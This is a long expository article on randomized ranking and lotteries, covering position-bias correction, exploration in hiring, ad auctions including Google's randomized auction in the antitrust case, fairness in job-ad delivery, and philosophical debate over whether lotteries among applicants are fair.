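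Now suppose the site swaps the two ads on a random 10 percent of pages. A's click rate falls to 2.5 percent in second place, so the site learns that this slot gets half as much attention. It can divide B's 3 percent by one half to get the correct rate of 6 percent. It can also apply this correction to clicks on the other 90 percent of pages. With 100,000 pages, the site can estimate the second slot's relative attention as 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.03.

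Thumbtack's swaps of neighbouring results use this idea while keeping most of the order intact. The correction assumes that position affects all ads equally. Since Goldman and Rao found large differences between types of ad, a site may need a separate estimate for each type.

A site that records each ad's chance of getting each position can also weight each click by one divided by the ad's chance of getting the position it was in. This compensates for positions in which the ad rarely appeared. It can't help with positions the ad had no chance of getting, which under a fixed sort means every position but one.

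### Choosing whom to interview in order to learn

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied exploration using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants after reading their résumés, and about 90 percent of interviews did not lead to a hire. The researchers defined an applicant's quality as the chance that the company would hire them if it interviewed them.

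They compared the recruiters' choices with two algorithms. One sorted applicants by their predicted chance of being hired. The other sorted by

predicted chance + 1.96 × exploration bonus,

where the bonus was larger for applicants whose education, work history and demographics were unusual in the training data. Both algorithms learned from the people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then chose among 39,947 later applicants. They updated after every 100 applicants and selected as many people as the recruiters had.

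| | Recruiters | Sort by prediction | Sort with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected applicants hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |

About 13 percent of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the Black and Hispanic share of the applicants selected by the bonus rule fell to 14 percent, still above the share among the recruiters' picks. The hire rate also fell slightly.

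The algorithms' hire rates are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms selected. Li and colleagues inferred the missing results from interviewed applicants with similar records. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had rejected weak applicants for reasons missing from the data. To check, the researchers compared strict and lenient recruiters, which they could do because the company assigned applications to recruiters at random. Applicants who passed a strict recruiter were no more likely to be hired than those who passed a lenient one, which suggests that recruiters did not see weaknesses that were missing from the data.

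A test on borderline applicants, who got interviews only because they had a lenient recruiter, was less conclusive. The company hired 8.5 percent of those with high scores under the bonus rule and 6.3 percent of those with low scores. The standard errors were 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The sort without a bonus also did much better than the recruiters, so the higher hire rate came from using a model rather than from exploring. The bonus made the shortlist more diverse, and the difference in hire rates between the two algorithms was not statistically significant. Over the 16 months, Li and colleagues saw no evidence that either algorithm learned, partly because they could update the algorithms only with applicants the company had interviewed.

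They therefore simulated a change in which Black applicants steadily improved until the company would hire every one it interviewed. The bonus rule detected the improvement much sooner than the ordinary sort. In other simulations, where a minority group's quality fell, the bonus rule selected far fewer applicants from that group. This evidence supports exploration when applicants change, but the simulated change was extreme.

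Unlike a lottery, the bonus rule always selects the same people from the same data, and a tiny difference in score can still decide who gets the last interview. The study therefore supports interviewing people the model has little data on, but it did not test whether an employer should choose among them by chance.

### Authors who compete for first place

Randomization can also change how candidates respond to the ranking. If Ben scores 0.499 and Ana 0.501, Ben can move from second to first under a fixed sort by raising his score by 0.003. Under merit sampling, the same increase raises his chance of going first from 49.9 to 50.05 percent. But small increases that make no difference in a sort can still help under merit sampling. Cleo, at 0.3, would not move up in a sort by reaching 0.31, but merit sampling would give her a slightly better chance of going first. Merit sampling therefore spreads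 the incentive to manipulate scores over more people and does not remove it.

Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, prove that a fixed sort can serve users worse than a randomized ranking when authors compete for first place. They assume that users read only the top result and that an author gains as much from a reader as the reader gains from the document. They look for equilibria, outcomes in which no author would benefit from writing a different document.

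Their theorem covers the following case. Cooking accounts for 70 percent of searches and gardening for 30 percent. Two authors each write one document, about cooking, gardening or both. A document on one topic is worth 1 to a reader interested in that topic. A mixed document is worth 0.9 to either kind of reader, because the reader has to find the relevant part.

Under a fixed sort, a document only about cooking always ranks above a mixed one in cooking searches. If both authors write about cooking, each takes the top spot half of the time and earns 0.35 per search on average. An author who switched to gardening would earn 0.30, and one who switched to a mixed document would earn 0.27. Both therefore write about cooking, and the 30 percent of users interested in gardening get nothing useful. The average value to users is 0.70.

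Now suppose the search engine puts a mixed document ahead of a cooking one in 32 percent of cooking searches. If one author switches to a mixed document, each earns about 0.47, and neither wants to change again. The average value to users rises to 0.95. In another equilibrium, both authors choose at random between the two kinds of document, and the average is 0.91. If the search engine returned to a fixed sort after one author had written the mixed document, the average would briefly be 0.97, but that author would earn only 0.27 and switch back to a cooking document.

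Ben Basat and colleagues also identify cases where the fixed sort remains best, such as when two equally good authors can each write about only one topic. If the two authors differ in quality, a sort guarantees users only half of the best possible value in equilibrium. Flipping a coin between two documents when the weaker is at least about 68 percent as good as the stronger raises the guarantee to 59 percent.

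Randomization can also make content authors' behaviour less predictable. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz prove that content authors who keep making profitable changes eventually settle on fixed choices under the Probability Ranking Principle, but need not do so under other ranking methods.

*The Search for Stability* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion in a model where writers incur a penalty for moving away from the document they wanted to write. Two identical writers may each try to match the search slightly better than the other until the gain no longer justifies the penalty. One then moves back toward the original document, which lets the other do less to match the search, and the competition starts again. The fixed sort can therefore result in no stable pair of documents, while some other ranking rules do better.

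### Effort spent on getting selected

In *Strategic Ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) study a school with a fixed number of places, whose applicants can work to raise their scores. Applicants dislike effort, and it benefits them only by improving their chance of admission. In equilibrium, effort raises scores but doesn't change the order of applicants' chances of admission, because more skilled applicants can reach any score with less effort.

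The school can still reduce this effort by using a lottery. Suppose it has places for 20 percent of applicants, whose skill is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An applicant's score is skill multiplied by the square root of effort. Admission is worth 1 to the applicant, and effort e costs e². With these formulas, which Liu and colleagues use in their charts, the results are:

| | Admit the top 20% | Give the top 40% a half chance each |
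|---|---|---|
| Total cost of effort, as a share of the places' value | 65% | 39% |
| Average score of those admitted | 1.60 | 1.01 |
| Average skill of those admitted | 1.80 | 1.60 |

The lottery reduces the effort because applicants compete for a half chance of admission instead of a certain place. Liu and colleagues assume that the school values higher scores, so it would prefer to admit the top 20 percent outright. But if the effort only polishes an application, the school loses only the difference in skill, which is 11 percent here. They also prove that a school interested only in its own results can do better with several tiers of admission chances than with a strict cut-off when a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest. The tiers can help in this case because they make those at the top compete harder.

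A lottery can also help applicants who have fewer resources, without the school having to know who they are. Suppose half of the applicants get scores 20 percent lower for the same skill and effort. With a strict cut-off, the school admits 11 percent of them and 29 percent of the others, compared with 17 percent and 23 percent with the lottery.

Résumé tuning may resemble the case of useless effort. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, changing only a résumé's presentation often changed how small language models compared it with others. An applicant could ask a chatbot for ten versions and submit the one scored highest by a model like the employer's. The experiment shows that tuning could work, but not how often real applicants do it or how much they gain. If only some applicants know how to tune for the employer's model, tuning could also change the order, as unequal resources do in the school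 example.

### When fairness makes information more valuable

Singh and colleagues suggest that a fairness requirement can also give a principal more reason to improve its predictions. In their earlier example of a job site, the fixed sort recommends the safe majority applicant, for a utility of 1. Because the site can't tell which of the 20 minority applicants is best, merit sampling picks one of them at random, for a utility of 0.055.

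If the site could identify the best minority applicant, either rule would recommend that person, for a utility of 1.1. This information would raise utility by 0.1 for a site that sorts and by 1.045 for one that must use merit sampling, so the second site would be willing to pay about ten times as much for a test that provided it. Minority applicants bear most of the loss from the site's lack of information under a fixed sort, and merit sampling shifts more of that loss to the site.

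Singh and colleagues leave open whether a fairer principal always gains more from better information. A principal who uses the fairer rule, merit sampling, gains at least as much from perfect information as one who sorts, because both rules then yield the same utility and merit sampling never yields more than the sort beforehand.

With partial information, however, a weak test can be worth more to an employer that sorts than to one that uses merit sampling. Suppose an employer chooses between one applicant with a certain merit of 0.5 and another whose merit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its expected utility is 0.5 whether it sorts or uses merit sampling. A new test then changes the second applicant's chance of having merit 1 to either 60 or 40 percent, with equal probability. The sort picks the second applicant only after a good result, so the employer's average utility rises to 0.55. Merit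 sampling still picks the second applicant 40 percent of the time after a bad result, so the average rises only to 0.51.

### How much randomness each purpose needs

A platform can measure the effect of position by swapping neighbouring candidates on a small share of pages and stopping when its estimate is precise enough. It does not need to give low-ranked candidates a chance at the top.

Exploration may have to move a low-scoring candidate much further, but only while the platform has something useful to learn. If the ad campaign ends tonight, information about B will soon be useless, and the site should show the ad with the higher expected click rate. Merit sampling would still give B a 43 percent chance in the earlier example, because fairness depends on B's chance of being better, not on how the site can use the data. Similarly, an employer gains little from exploring if it will never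 hire for the same job again, but may gain a lot if it hires every month. Even then, it can use a score bonus instead of a lottery.

Randomness changes how candidates behave only if it lasts and candidates expect it. The right amount depends on their incentives and may be unrelated to uncertainty about merit. In the cooking example, the cooking document is known to be better for cooking searches, so merit sampling would always put it first. Yet users do better in the long run if the search engine puts the mixed document first 32 percent of the time.

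## Random order when ad positions are sold

A search engine sells its ad positions, so the order of the ads also determines what advertisers pay. Randomizing the order changes the engine's revenue and gives advertisers new reasons to bid high or low. The engine can also use randomization to raise prices, as documents from the US antitrust case against Google show.

### Bids, click rates and prices

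Advertisers usually bid an amount per click. The engine multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click to get the expected revenue from showing the ad, then sorts the ads by that figure. Many engines also add a term for quality. Google's score, known internally as LTV for "long-term value", includes quality.

Suppose three shoe shops compete for two slots, and any ad gets half as many clicks in the second slot as in the first:

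| Shop | Bid per click | Click rate in first slot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $2.00 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Birch | $3.00 | 6% | 0.18 |
| Cedar | $1.25 | 8% | 0.10 |

Birch bids the most, but Alder goes first because more people click on its ad. Cedar doesn't appear.

In Overture's early auctions, advertisers paid what they bid. Google was first to switch to a second-price rule, and the other major search engines soon followed, according to *On the Stability of Generalized Second Price Auctions with Budgets* (2013). Under this rule, the *generalized second-price auction*, each advertiser pays the lowest price per click that would keep its position. Alder needs a score of 0.18 to match Birch, so it pays 0.18/0.10, or $1.80. Birch pays 0.10/0.06, or $1.67. Over 1,000 pages, Alder pays $180 for 100 clicks and Birch pays $50 for 30, so the search engine earns $230.

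*On Revenue Maximization in Second-Price Ad Auctions* (2009) notes that with one slot, this becomes an ordinary second-price auction, where advertisers do best by bidding what a click is worth to them. With two slots, they may do better by bidding less. If a click is worth $2.00 to Alder, its profit in first place is 20 cents on each of 100 clicks, or $20. If it lowered its bid to $1.50, it would drop to second place and get 50 clicks, paying $1.00 for each, for a profit of $50. The engine's revenue would fall to $200.

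### When truthful bidding pays

An auction is *truthful* if no advertiser can ever do better than to bid its true value per click. A 1981 result by the economist Roger Myerson implies that an ad auction can be truthful if and only if raising a bid never lowers the advertiser's expected clicks.

Let x(b) be the expected clicks and p(b) the expected payment of an advertiser who bids b. An advertiser with value v must not gain by bidding b, and one with value b must not gain by bidding v:

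v × x(v) − p(v) ≥ v × x(b) − p(b)

b × x(b) − p(b) ≥ b × x(v) − p(v)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the payments gives

(v − b)(x(v) − x(b)) ≥ 0,

so the higher bid must get at least as many clicks. If an advertiser who bids nothing pays nothing, the payment must be

p(b) = b × x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(t) dt.

The engine charges for each click the lowest bid that would have won it. With a fixed order, Alder could get 50 clicks by bidding $1.00 and another 50 by raising its bid to $1.80, so it pays 50 × $1.00 + 50 × $1.80, or $140. Birch still pays $50, and the engine earns $190.

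Now suppose the engine swaps the two ads on a random quarter of pages whenever the lower score is at least 80 percent of the higher one. Cedar still never appears. Alder's clicks depend on its bid as follows:

| Alder's bid | Expected clicks per 1,000 pages |
|---|---|
| Below $1.00 | 0 |
| $1.00 to $1.44 | 50 |
| $1.44 to $1.80 | 62.5 |
| $1.80 to $2.25 | 87.5 |
| Above $2.25 | 100 |

An advertiser's clicks never fall as its bid rises, so the auction can be truthful. Alder bids $2.00 and pays for 50 clicks at $1.00, 12.5 at $1.44 and 25 at $1.80, for a total of $113. Birch pays for 30 clicks at $1.67 and 7.5 at $2.67, for a total of $70. If the engine instead swapped the ads on 60 percent of close pages, Alder would get 80 clicks by bidding just below the amount needed to beat Birch and 70 by bidding just above it, so no payment rule could make the auction truthful.

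The engine must also change its prices when it adds swaps. If it kept the ordinary second-price charges, Alder could bid $1.50 and get 62.5 clicks at $1.00 each, for a profit of $62.50. Alder would make only $17.50 by bidding its true value.

### How swaps change revenue

With truthful payments, the swaps reduce the engine's revenue from $190 to $183, because Alder no longer pays for first place on every page. But when one advertiser is far ahead, the same kind of rule can raise revenue without changing what anyone sees.

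Suppose a click is worth $4.00 to Alder, Alder bids that amount, and the engine counts two ads as close if the lower score is at least half the higher. Alder's score is now 0.40 and Birch's is 0.18, so the engine never swaps them. But Alder would have faced swaps at any bid up to $3.60, so it pays $3.60 for each of its last 12.5 clicks, which raises its total payment from $140 under a fixed order to $152.50. With the original bids, this wider definition of "close" would reduce the engine's revenue from $190 to $170. Whether the engine gains overall depends on how often one advertiser is far ahead.

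*Ranking and Tradeoffs in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2013) uses a general test for whether changing the order raises expected revenue. It replaces each advertiser's value per click, v, with a *virtual value*,

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F(v) is the probability that an advertiser's value is at most v, and f is the corresponding density. Moving one ad above another raises expected revenue if the ad moving up has the higher virtual value times click rate. If values are spread evenly from 0 to $3.50, then φ(v) = 2v − 3.50. Alder's virtual value of $0.50 times its click rate gives 5 cents, and Birch's $2.50 gives 15 cents. The engine would therefore earn more on average by putting Birch first.

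This test averages over all the bids the engine might receive, so a swap can still lose money for a particular set of bids, as it does here. The test also implies that an engine doesn't need randomness to maximize revenue if its operator knows how advertisers' values are distributed. Swapping these two ads a quarter of the time captures only part of the gain from always putting Birch first. Randomness is more useful for charging the leader more while keeping the usual order on most pages.

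### Google's randomized auction

In October 2019, Google staff reviewed a plan to launch a randomized generalized second-price auction, or rGSP. Wang sent the notes to colleagues, and they became a trial exhibit (Wang 2019, *AQER Notes*). Under the rule they describe, two ads with "close" LTV scores would have some probability of being swapped. An advertiser who raised its bid would gradually get more clicks, as if there were "virtual positions" between first and second place. Alder's bids between $1.44 and $2.25 work the same way.

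The presentation described this as "selling a winning probability". It listed benefits including a wide range of possible prices and avoiding a "winner takes all" problem. One employee pointed out that the swaps would also produce data for separating an ad's quality from the effect of its position. Another asked whether this exploration led to better quality, and a colleague answered that they hadn't seen that it did.

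Google's undated design note *Randomization we can explain to advertisers* (2023), which became public during the trial, discusses prices in more detail. It aims to replace "format pricing", which charged advertisers for the extra clicks they got from larger ad formats and so gave them a reason to opt out of those formats. It also aims to ensure that clicks never fall as an advertiser's bid rises, which is the condition for truthful bidding. Another concern in the note is that the second advertiser would "free ride" on swaps, as Alder does when it bids $1.50 under ordinary second-price charges.

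Another requirement was that the top advertiser should not be able to take clicks from lower ones by raising its bid without limit. A rule that swaps ads only when their scores are close has trouble meeting this requirement. In the shoe example, Birch's clicks fall from 37.5 to 30 if Alder bids more than $2.25.

The note also says the system should be easy to tune and able to raise prices "in small increments over time", which it calls "inflation". Its writers did not want to tell advertisers "we randomize" because they expected "perception problems", and one commenter suggested talking about "expectation" instead. Advertisers would have found the swaps hard to detect because Google reported an ad's average position. Alder's average would be 1.25 with the swaps, the same as if a competitor had outbid it on a quarter of pages.

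These documents show that Google's staff saw randomization partly as a pricing tool, but not how much it raised prices. The design note is a proposal, the comments are the views of individual employees, and the public versions of both exhibits are redacted.

At closing arguments, the two sides disagreed about what the swaps were for. Digiday's *Google’s antitrust trial spotlights search ads on the final day* reports that Google said they helped to prevent runaway auctions. The Justice Department said that they pushed advertisers to bid more to avoid being swapped, and that prices rose on average. Google also argued that rGSP gave users a better experience, according to Search Engine Land's *What is RGSP?*

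The Justice Department's argument depends on how Google set its charges. If the charges made truthful bidding each advertiser's best choice, Alder would gain nothing by bidding more than $2.00 to escape the swaps. But ordinary second-price auctions can lead advertisers to bid less than a click is worth to them, and swaps with suitable charges could lead them to raise their bids. Even if no bids changed, an advertiser far ahead of its rivals could pay more, as in the $4.00 example.

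In August 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads. Its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies says that Google's changes to its ad auctions had raised prices for years without advertisers noticing. The court found that Google intentionally raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations. This finding covers the auction changes together and does not separate out how much of the increase came from random swaps.

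### Disclosure as the remedy

The plaintiffs asked the court to make Google file monthly reports of every change to its text ad auctions. The court agreed that Google should disclose material changes, but worried that reporting all of them could mean thousands of disclosures a year. It told the plaintiffs and a new Technical Committee to focus on launches and on changes that Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's price by more than some percentage.

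The court's *Final Judgment* of December 5, 2025, requires Google to report such changes to the committee and the plaintiffs. Google must either show how it disclosed each change to the public or explain why it doesn't need to. It doesn't have to report experiments, but it must report changes that result from them. The auction provisions don't prohibit random swaps.

A threshold could miss the gradual increases that the court criticized. If Google had to report only changes that raised prices by more than 5 percent, it could raise prices by 10.5 percent in total through ten unreported increases of 1 percent. The parameters would need to count related changes together or cover launches regardless of their effect on price.

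The court also refused to make Google give advertisers data on each ad shown, including its position and LTV score, because the plaintiffs had not shown that this would increase competition. Such data could have helped advertisers detect swaps. Under the judgment, advertisers may learn that the auction has changed, but not that a random swap moved their ad out of first place on a particular page.

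Both sides appealed, according to KGI's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), so the disclosure requirement could still change. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). In August 2026, they told the trial court that they were still negotiating terms for the committee's staff (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026).

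The European Commission is also looking at Google's ad prices. In a letter of February 9, it said it suspected Google of "artificially increasing the clearing price" of ad auctions, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hit by EU Antitrust Probe Over Search Ads Pricing* (2026). It had not announced a formal investigation at the time (Engadget, *EU reportedly opens another probe into Google's ads pricing*).

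### What advertisers can ask for

Google's rule looks much like the earlier proposal to randomize only close calls, but it differs in how the platform decides what is close. Merit sampling would swap two ads only as often as the click data leaves their order in doubt. The bids are known exactly, so two ads with long records and different scores would hardly ever be swapped. A rule designed to set prices could keep swapping them however much data the platform had. The exhibits redact the parameters, so outsiders can't tell whether Google linked its swaps to uncertainty.

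Advertisers can buy a higher place by bidding more, so they have a weaker claim than job applicants to a particular share of attention. They can more reasonably ask to know the auction's rules and to get results similar to those of a rival with a similar ad and bid. Randomly swapping ads can help make these results similar, since an advertiser that enters many auctions gets close to its average share. But swaps can also let the platform charge more for first place, so advertisers need to know how the platform sets prices and how often swaps occur.

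### Who gets to see a job ad

People who might see the ads have a different claim, because someone who never sees a job ad may miss a chance to apply without knowing it. Swapping positions does little for this person. Google's design note proposed keeping the same ads on the page and changing their positions and formats, so a missing job ad would still be missing.

Audits have found large differences in who sees job ads. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook ads with the same target audience. Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was about 90 percent male, while ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was about 85 percent female. Because some of this difference could reflect who was qualified, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) compared ads for jobs with similar requirements. They still found a gender skew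 on Facebook, but not on LinkedIn.

A fixed sort can produce such a skew from tiny differences. Suppose an employer's ad is worth $1.00 on Alice's page and $1.02 on Bob's, perhaps because the platform predicts that Bob is slightly more likely to click. A shoe shop's ad is worth $1.01 on both pages. If each page has one slot and the ad with the highest value gets it, Bob always sees the job ad and Alice never does.

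*Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) addresses this with *value stability*, which requires that two users have similar chances of seeing each ad if every advertiser places similar values on them. One rule that satisfies this, *proportional allocation*, shows each ad with probability equal to its value divided by the sum of all the values. Alice then sees the job ad 49.8 percent of the time and Bob 50.2 percent. The purpose of this randomization is fairness between users, and value stability does not require similar treatment for two ads of similar value.

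Proportional allocation can greatly reduce the average value of the ads shown. If one ad is worth $10 and 90 others are worth $1 each, the best ad appears a tenth of the time, and the average value falls from $10 to $1.90. The 2020 paper proposes other designs that come close to the best possible trade-off between value and stability.

Revenue can fall even when all the ads are equally valuable. Suppose two advertisers each value an appearance at $1. Under proportional allocation, an advertiser that bids b against a rival's $1 bid has a b/(b + 1) chance of appearing. If payments are set so that truthful bidding is optimal, each advertiser pays 0.5 − (1 − ln 2), or about 19 cents, on average. The platform earns 39 cents from the two advertisers, compared with $1 in a second-price auction. With ten such advertisers, it would earn only 48 cents.

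Value stability also depends on the advertisers' bids. If the employer bids $1 for either user, but the shoe shop bids $2 for Alice and $1 for Bob, Alice sees the job ad a third of the time and Bob sees it half of the time. The employer treats them equally, but the shop's higher bid for Alice reduces her chance of seeing the job ad. Value stability doesn't prevent this, because the shop values the two users very differently.

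*Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (2022) extends the idea to pages with several slots, but it treats two users as similar only if they also have similar click rates. A qualified person who rarely clicks on job ads may therefore get less protection than an equally qualified person who often does.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta, which owns Facebook, adopted a different approach after the Justice Department accused it of discrimination in housing ads. In a 2022 settlement, it agreed to use what it calls the Variance Reduction System. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the system compares the people who see a housing, job or credit ad with the people eligible to see it. It originally compared them by gender and race, and later also by age. If too many men see an ad, the system changes the bids to slow delivery to men or speed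 up delivery to women.

Suppose that half of the eligible audience are women, but 600 of an ad's first 1,000 appearances are to men. To even out the totals after 2,000 appearances, Meta's system would have to show the ad to 600 women and 400 men in the second thousand. Like the controllers described earlier, it corrects past differences instead of drawing a random order. Meta designed the system not to use an individual's demographic attributes directly when choosing bids, but if it works, the effect is much the same as if it did use them.

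*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) identifies several weaknesses in the system and the settlement. The settlement counts how often an ad appears, not how many people see it, so 1,000 appearances to women could mean 1,000 women who each see the ad once or 200 who each see it five times. Meta can also narrow the gap by showing an ad to fewer people. If it cuts an ad's appearances to men from 600 to 400 and leaves those to women at 400, the counts are equal, but women see the ad no more often than before. The settlement also lets Meta apply the system only to small advertisers.

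In experiments with real ads, the system reduced the differences between groups, but advertisers paid more for each person they reached, so a fixed budget bought less exposure for job and housing ads. An alternative proposed in the same evaluation reached more people in every group at a lower cost to advertisers, so fairness does not require the extra cost.

These tests show how the system performed up to mid-2025, but not whether Meta still uses it at the end of 2026. Even if it does, balanced totals for men and women don't measure how individuals are treated. Alice could still miss every job ad while other women see enough of them to make up the difference. A value-stable auction would give her nearly the same chance as Bob of seeing an ad whenever advertisers value the two similarly.

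## Whether a lottery among applicants is fair

An advertiser that loses one random swap may win the next within seconds, but an applicant who loses a draw for a job may not see a similar vacancy for months. Singh and colleagues proposed merit sampling for both applicants and products, but accept that randomizing feels more natural for products. Randomizing applicants causes unease partly because a fair chance can still lead to an unfair result.

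### Before and after the draw

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally promising and compete for one job. A coin flip is fair *ex ante*, before the coin lands, because each has a 50 percent chance. It is not fair *ex post*, after the coin lands, because only one of them gets the job. If two equally good ads compete this way many times, the outcome becomes nearly fair ex post too. After 100 flips, each ad will usually have won between 40 and 60 times. After a million, each ad's share of wins will usually be within 0.1 percentage points of half.

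Repeated lotteries help job seekers in another way, because each person needs only one job. If the draws are independent, someone with a 5 percent chance at each of 50 vacancies has a 92 percent chance of at least one offer.

Singh and colleagues give two practical reasons why lotteries seem less suitable for a single important decision. An employer with a lot at stake will be less willing to give up quality for fairness. Outsiders also can't check a single draw, because if an employer announces that Ben had an even chance and lost, the result doesn't show whether anyone flipped a coin. Outsiders can check the same promise from an ad platform over many draws, since a fair coin would make Ben's ad lose 20 times in a row only about once in a million tries. An employer could let outsiders check a single draw by holding it in front of witnesses.

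They think a coin flip is still fairer than an arbitrary fixed choice when an employer can't tell the applicants apart, because it at least gives each applicant an equal chance beforehand. They suspect that many decision-makers care more about making defensible decisions than fair ones. Choosing an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 follows a clear rule, but they call it essentially random tie-breaking. If each average had a standard error of 0.05 as a measure of ability, the applicant with 3.91 would have only a 56 percent chance of being the more able one.

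The grade rule has one advantage over an unwitnessed draw, since a rejected applicant can check that the employer followed it. The argument also covers only applicants who are nearly indistinguishable, so it doesn't justify letting Cleo, who scores 0.3, compete with Ana, who scores 0.6.

### Broome's argument from claims

The philosopher John Broome offers a broader argument, which applies even when the decision-maker knows everything about the candidates. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he asked when fairness requires random selection and argued that utilitarianism can't answer the question properly. He developed his theory in a 1990 essay, which Piller quotes at length in *Treating Broome Fairly*.

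Broome calls a reason for giving someone a good a *claim* if it is a duty owed to that person. Claims can come from sources such as needs, rights and debts of gratitude. The profit an employer would make from hiring someone is a reason to hire them, but it is not a claim. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so it depends only on how one person's treatment compares with another's.

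If Ana and Ben have equal claims to a job, the only perfectly fair outcome is that neither gets it. That would waste the job, so the employer has a good reason to accept some unfairness. Hiring Ana outright gives Ben neither the job nor a chance at it. A coin flip leaves the outcome just as unequal but gives them both the same chance, so it is the fairest way to fill the job.

Suppose that Ben's claim is slightly weaker than Ana's. Broome finds it implausible that Ben's fair chance should then fall from one half to zero. If a lottery were right only when claims were exactly equal, the smallest difference between them would outweigh all the fairness a lottery brings, and Broome thinks fairness matters more than that. He writes that weaker claims "must not simply be overridden by stronger ones."

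*Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) describes a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of their claim. If Ana, Ben and Cleo have claims of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, their chances are 43, 36 and 21 percent.

Like proportional exposure, this lottery doesn't depend on uncertainty. If an employer knew for certain that Ana's and Ben's claims were 6 and 5, Ben would still have a 45 percent chance.

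Broome also distinguishes a person's claim from their usefulness. In one of his examples, someone must go on a mission that will probably kill them, and one candidate's talents would make success more likely. Broome thinks all the candidates have an equal claim to stay behind, so fairness calls for an equal lottery, although the mission's success may matter more than fairness. By the same reasoning, Ana's higher expected output is a reason to hire her but doesn't automatically give her a stronger claim to the job. An applicant who badly needs the work might have a stronger claim. A lottery weighted by predicted scores therefore fits Broome's theory only if applicants' claims come from merit.

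### When one claim is much stronger

Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, rejects weighted lotteries. In his main example, you need a medicine to save your life and I need it to save my little finger. If a life is a thousand times as important as a finger, the lottery would give me roughly one chance in a thousand. Hooker thinks it would be wrong to take even that risk. He also considers two people who both deserve something, one four times as much as the other. He sees nothing unfair in giving it to the more deserving person, and an 80/20 lottery seems less fair to him.

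Hooker writes that we hope the most deserving candidate gets the job, and that we don't divide it in proportion to what each candidate deserves. He accepts a lottery when claims are equal and the good can't be divided, because an equal chance is then the best available substitute for an equal share. This reasoning doesn't support lotteries with unequal chances.

Piller replies that the medicine example is misleading because saving a life also does far more good than saving a finger. He prefers a case where both people would benefit equally, in which two colleagues finish a task early and one of them can go home. If one did nine hours of the work and the other did one, Piller agrees with Hooker that the first should go home. If one did only slightly more than the other, he thinks a lottery is fairer.

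Piller argues that under Broome's theory either a weighted lottery or choosing the stronger claim can be fairer, because an employer has to weigh a different kind of unfairness in each. If two people have claims of 51 and 49, choosing the stronger claim denies the other person a 49 percent chance, while a lottery risks only a slightly unfair outcome. With claims of 90 and 10, the weaker claimant loses only a 10 percent chance, but a lottery might reward that person for a ninth of the other's work. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall only between people with similar claims. Broome recommended lotteries for claims that are "equal or roughly equal."

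Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, gives lotteries an even smaller role. On this view, the fairness of the outcome always comes first, and the fairness that a lottery adds matters only when the possible outcomes are equally fair. An applicant with a stronger claim would therefore always be chosen over one with a weaker claim, even if the difference were slight.

These objections seem to count heavily against merit sampling, which gives an applicant who scores 0.1 a 10 percent chance of beating one who scores 0.9. But a defender can answer that the scores are predictions and don't measure the strength of an applicant's claim. Piller's second colleague certainly did less work, whereas the applicant who scores 0.1 may turn out to be fully suitable and so have as strong a claim as anyone.

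The answer is only partly convincing, because the draw contains no information about who is suitable. If the two applicants' chances are independent, there is an 81 percent probability that the first is suitable and the second is not. So when the lottery picks the second applicant, it usually passes over a suitable person for an unsuitable one. At 0.501 and 0.499, the probability of that mistake falls to about 25 percent, and an employer who always picks the first applicant is almost as likely to pass over a suitable second applicant for an unsuitable first.

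### What an employer owes applicants

All of this assumes that applicants have claims to the job. A need does not create a claim against everyone who could meet it. In Piller's example, someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim to one from a neighbour they have helped, but not from most other people. A private company could similarly say that it owes nobody a job.

Jain, Creel and Wilson reply in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) that some claims exist only while someone is handing out a good. The best candidate has no claim to work at a company that isn't hiring, but may have a stronger claim than others once it has an opening. Hooker suggests that prior agreements usually decide whether the person with the strongest claim should get the whole good. On his view, an employer that has promised to hire the strongest applicant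 would wrong that person by holding a lottery, while an employer that announced a lottery among finalists would owe each of them an honest draw.

Applicants also have a more modest claim, which is that the employer should consider their applications properly. Piller imagines a teacher who marks essays by throwing dice. The students all get the same treatment, so the teacher is not unfair in Broome's sense, but they can complain that the teacher doesn't take their work seriously. Applicants can make the same complaint about an employer who draws names from a pile of unread applications. A draw among people the employer has already assessed is easier to justify.

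Hooker thinks such examples show a flaw in the theory. If he owes Jack and Jill £50 each and burns all his money, he has treated them equally but not fairly. He therefore adds that fairness also requires satisfying claims as far as possible. Without that addition, an employer could be perfectly fair to all its applicants by cancelling the vacancy. Broome agrees that people should satisfy claims but treats this as a moral requirement separate from fairness.

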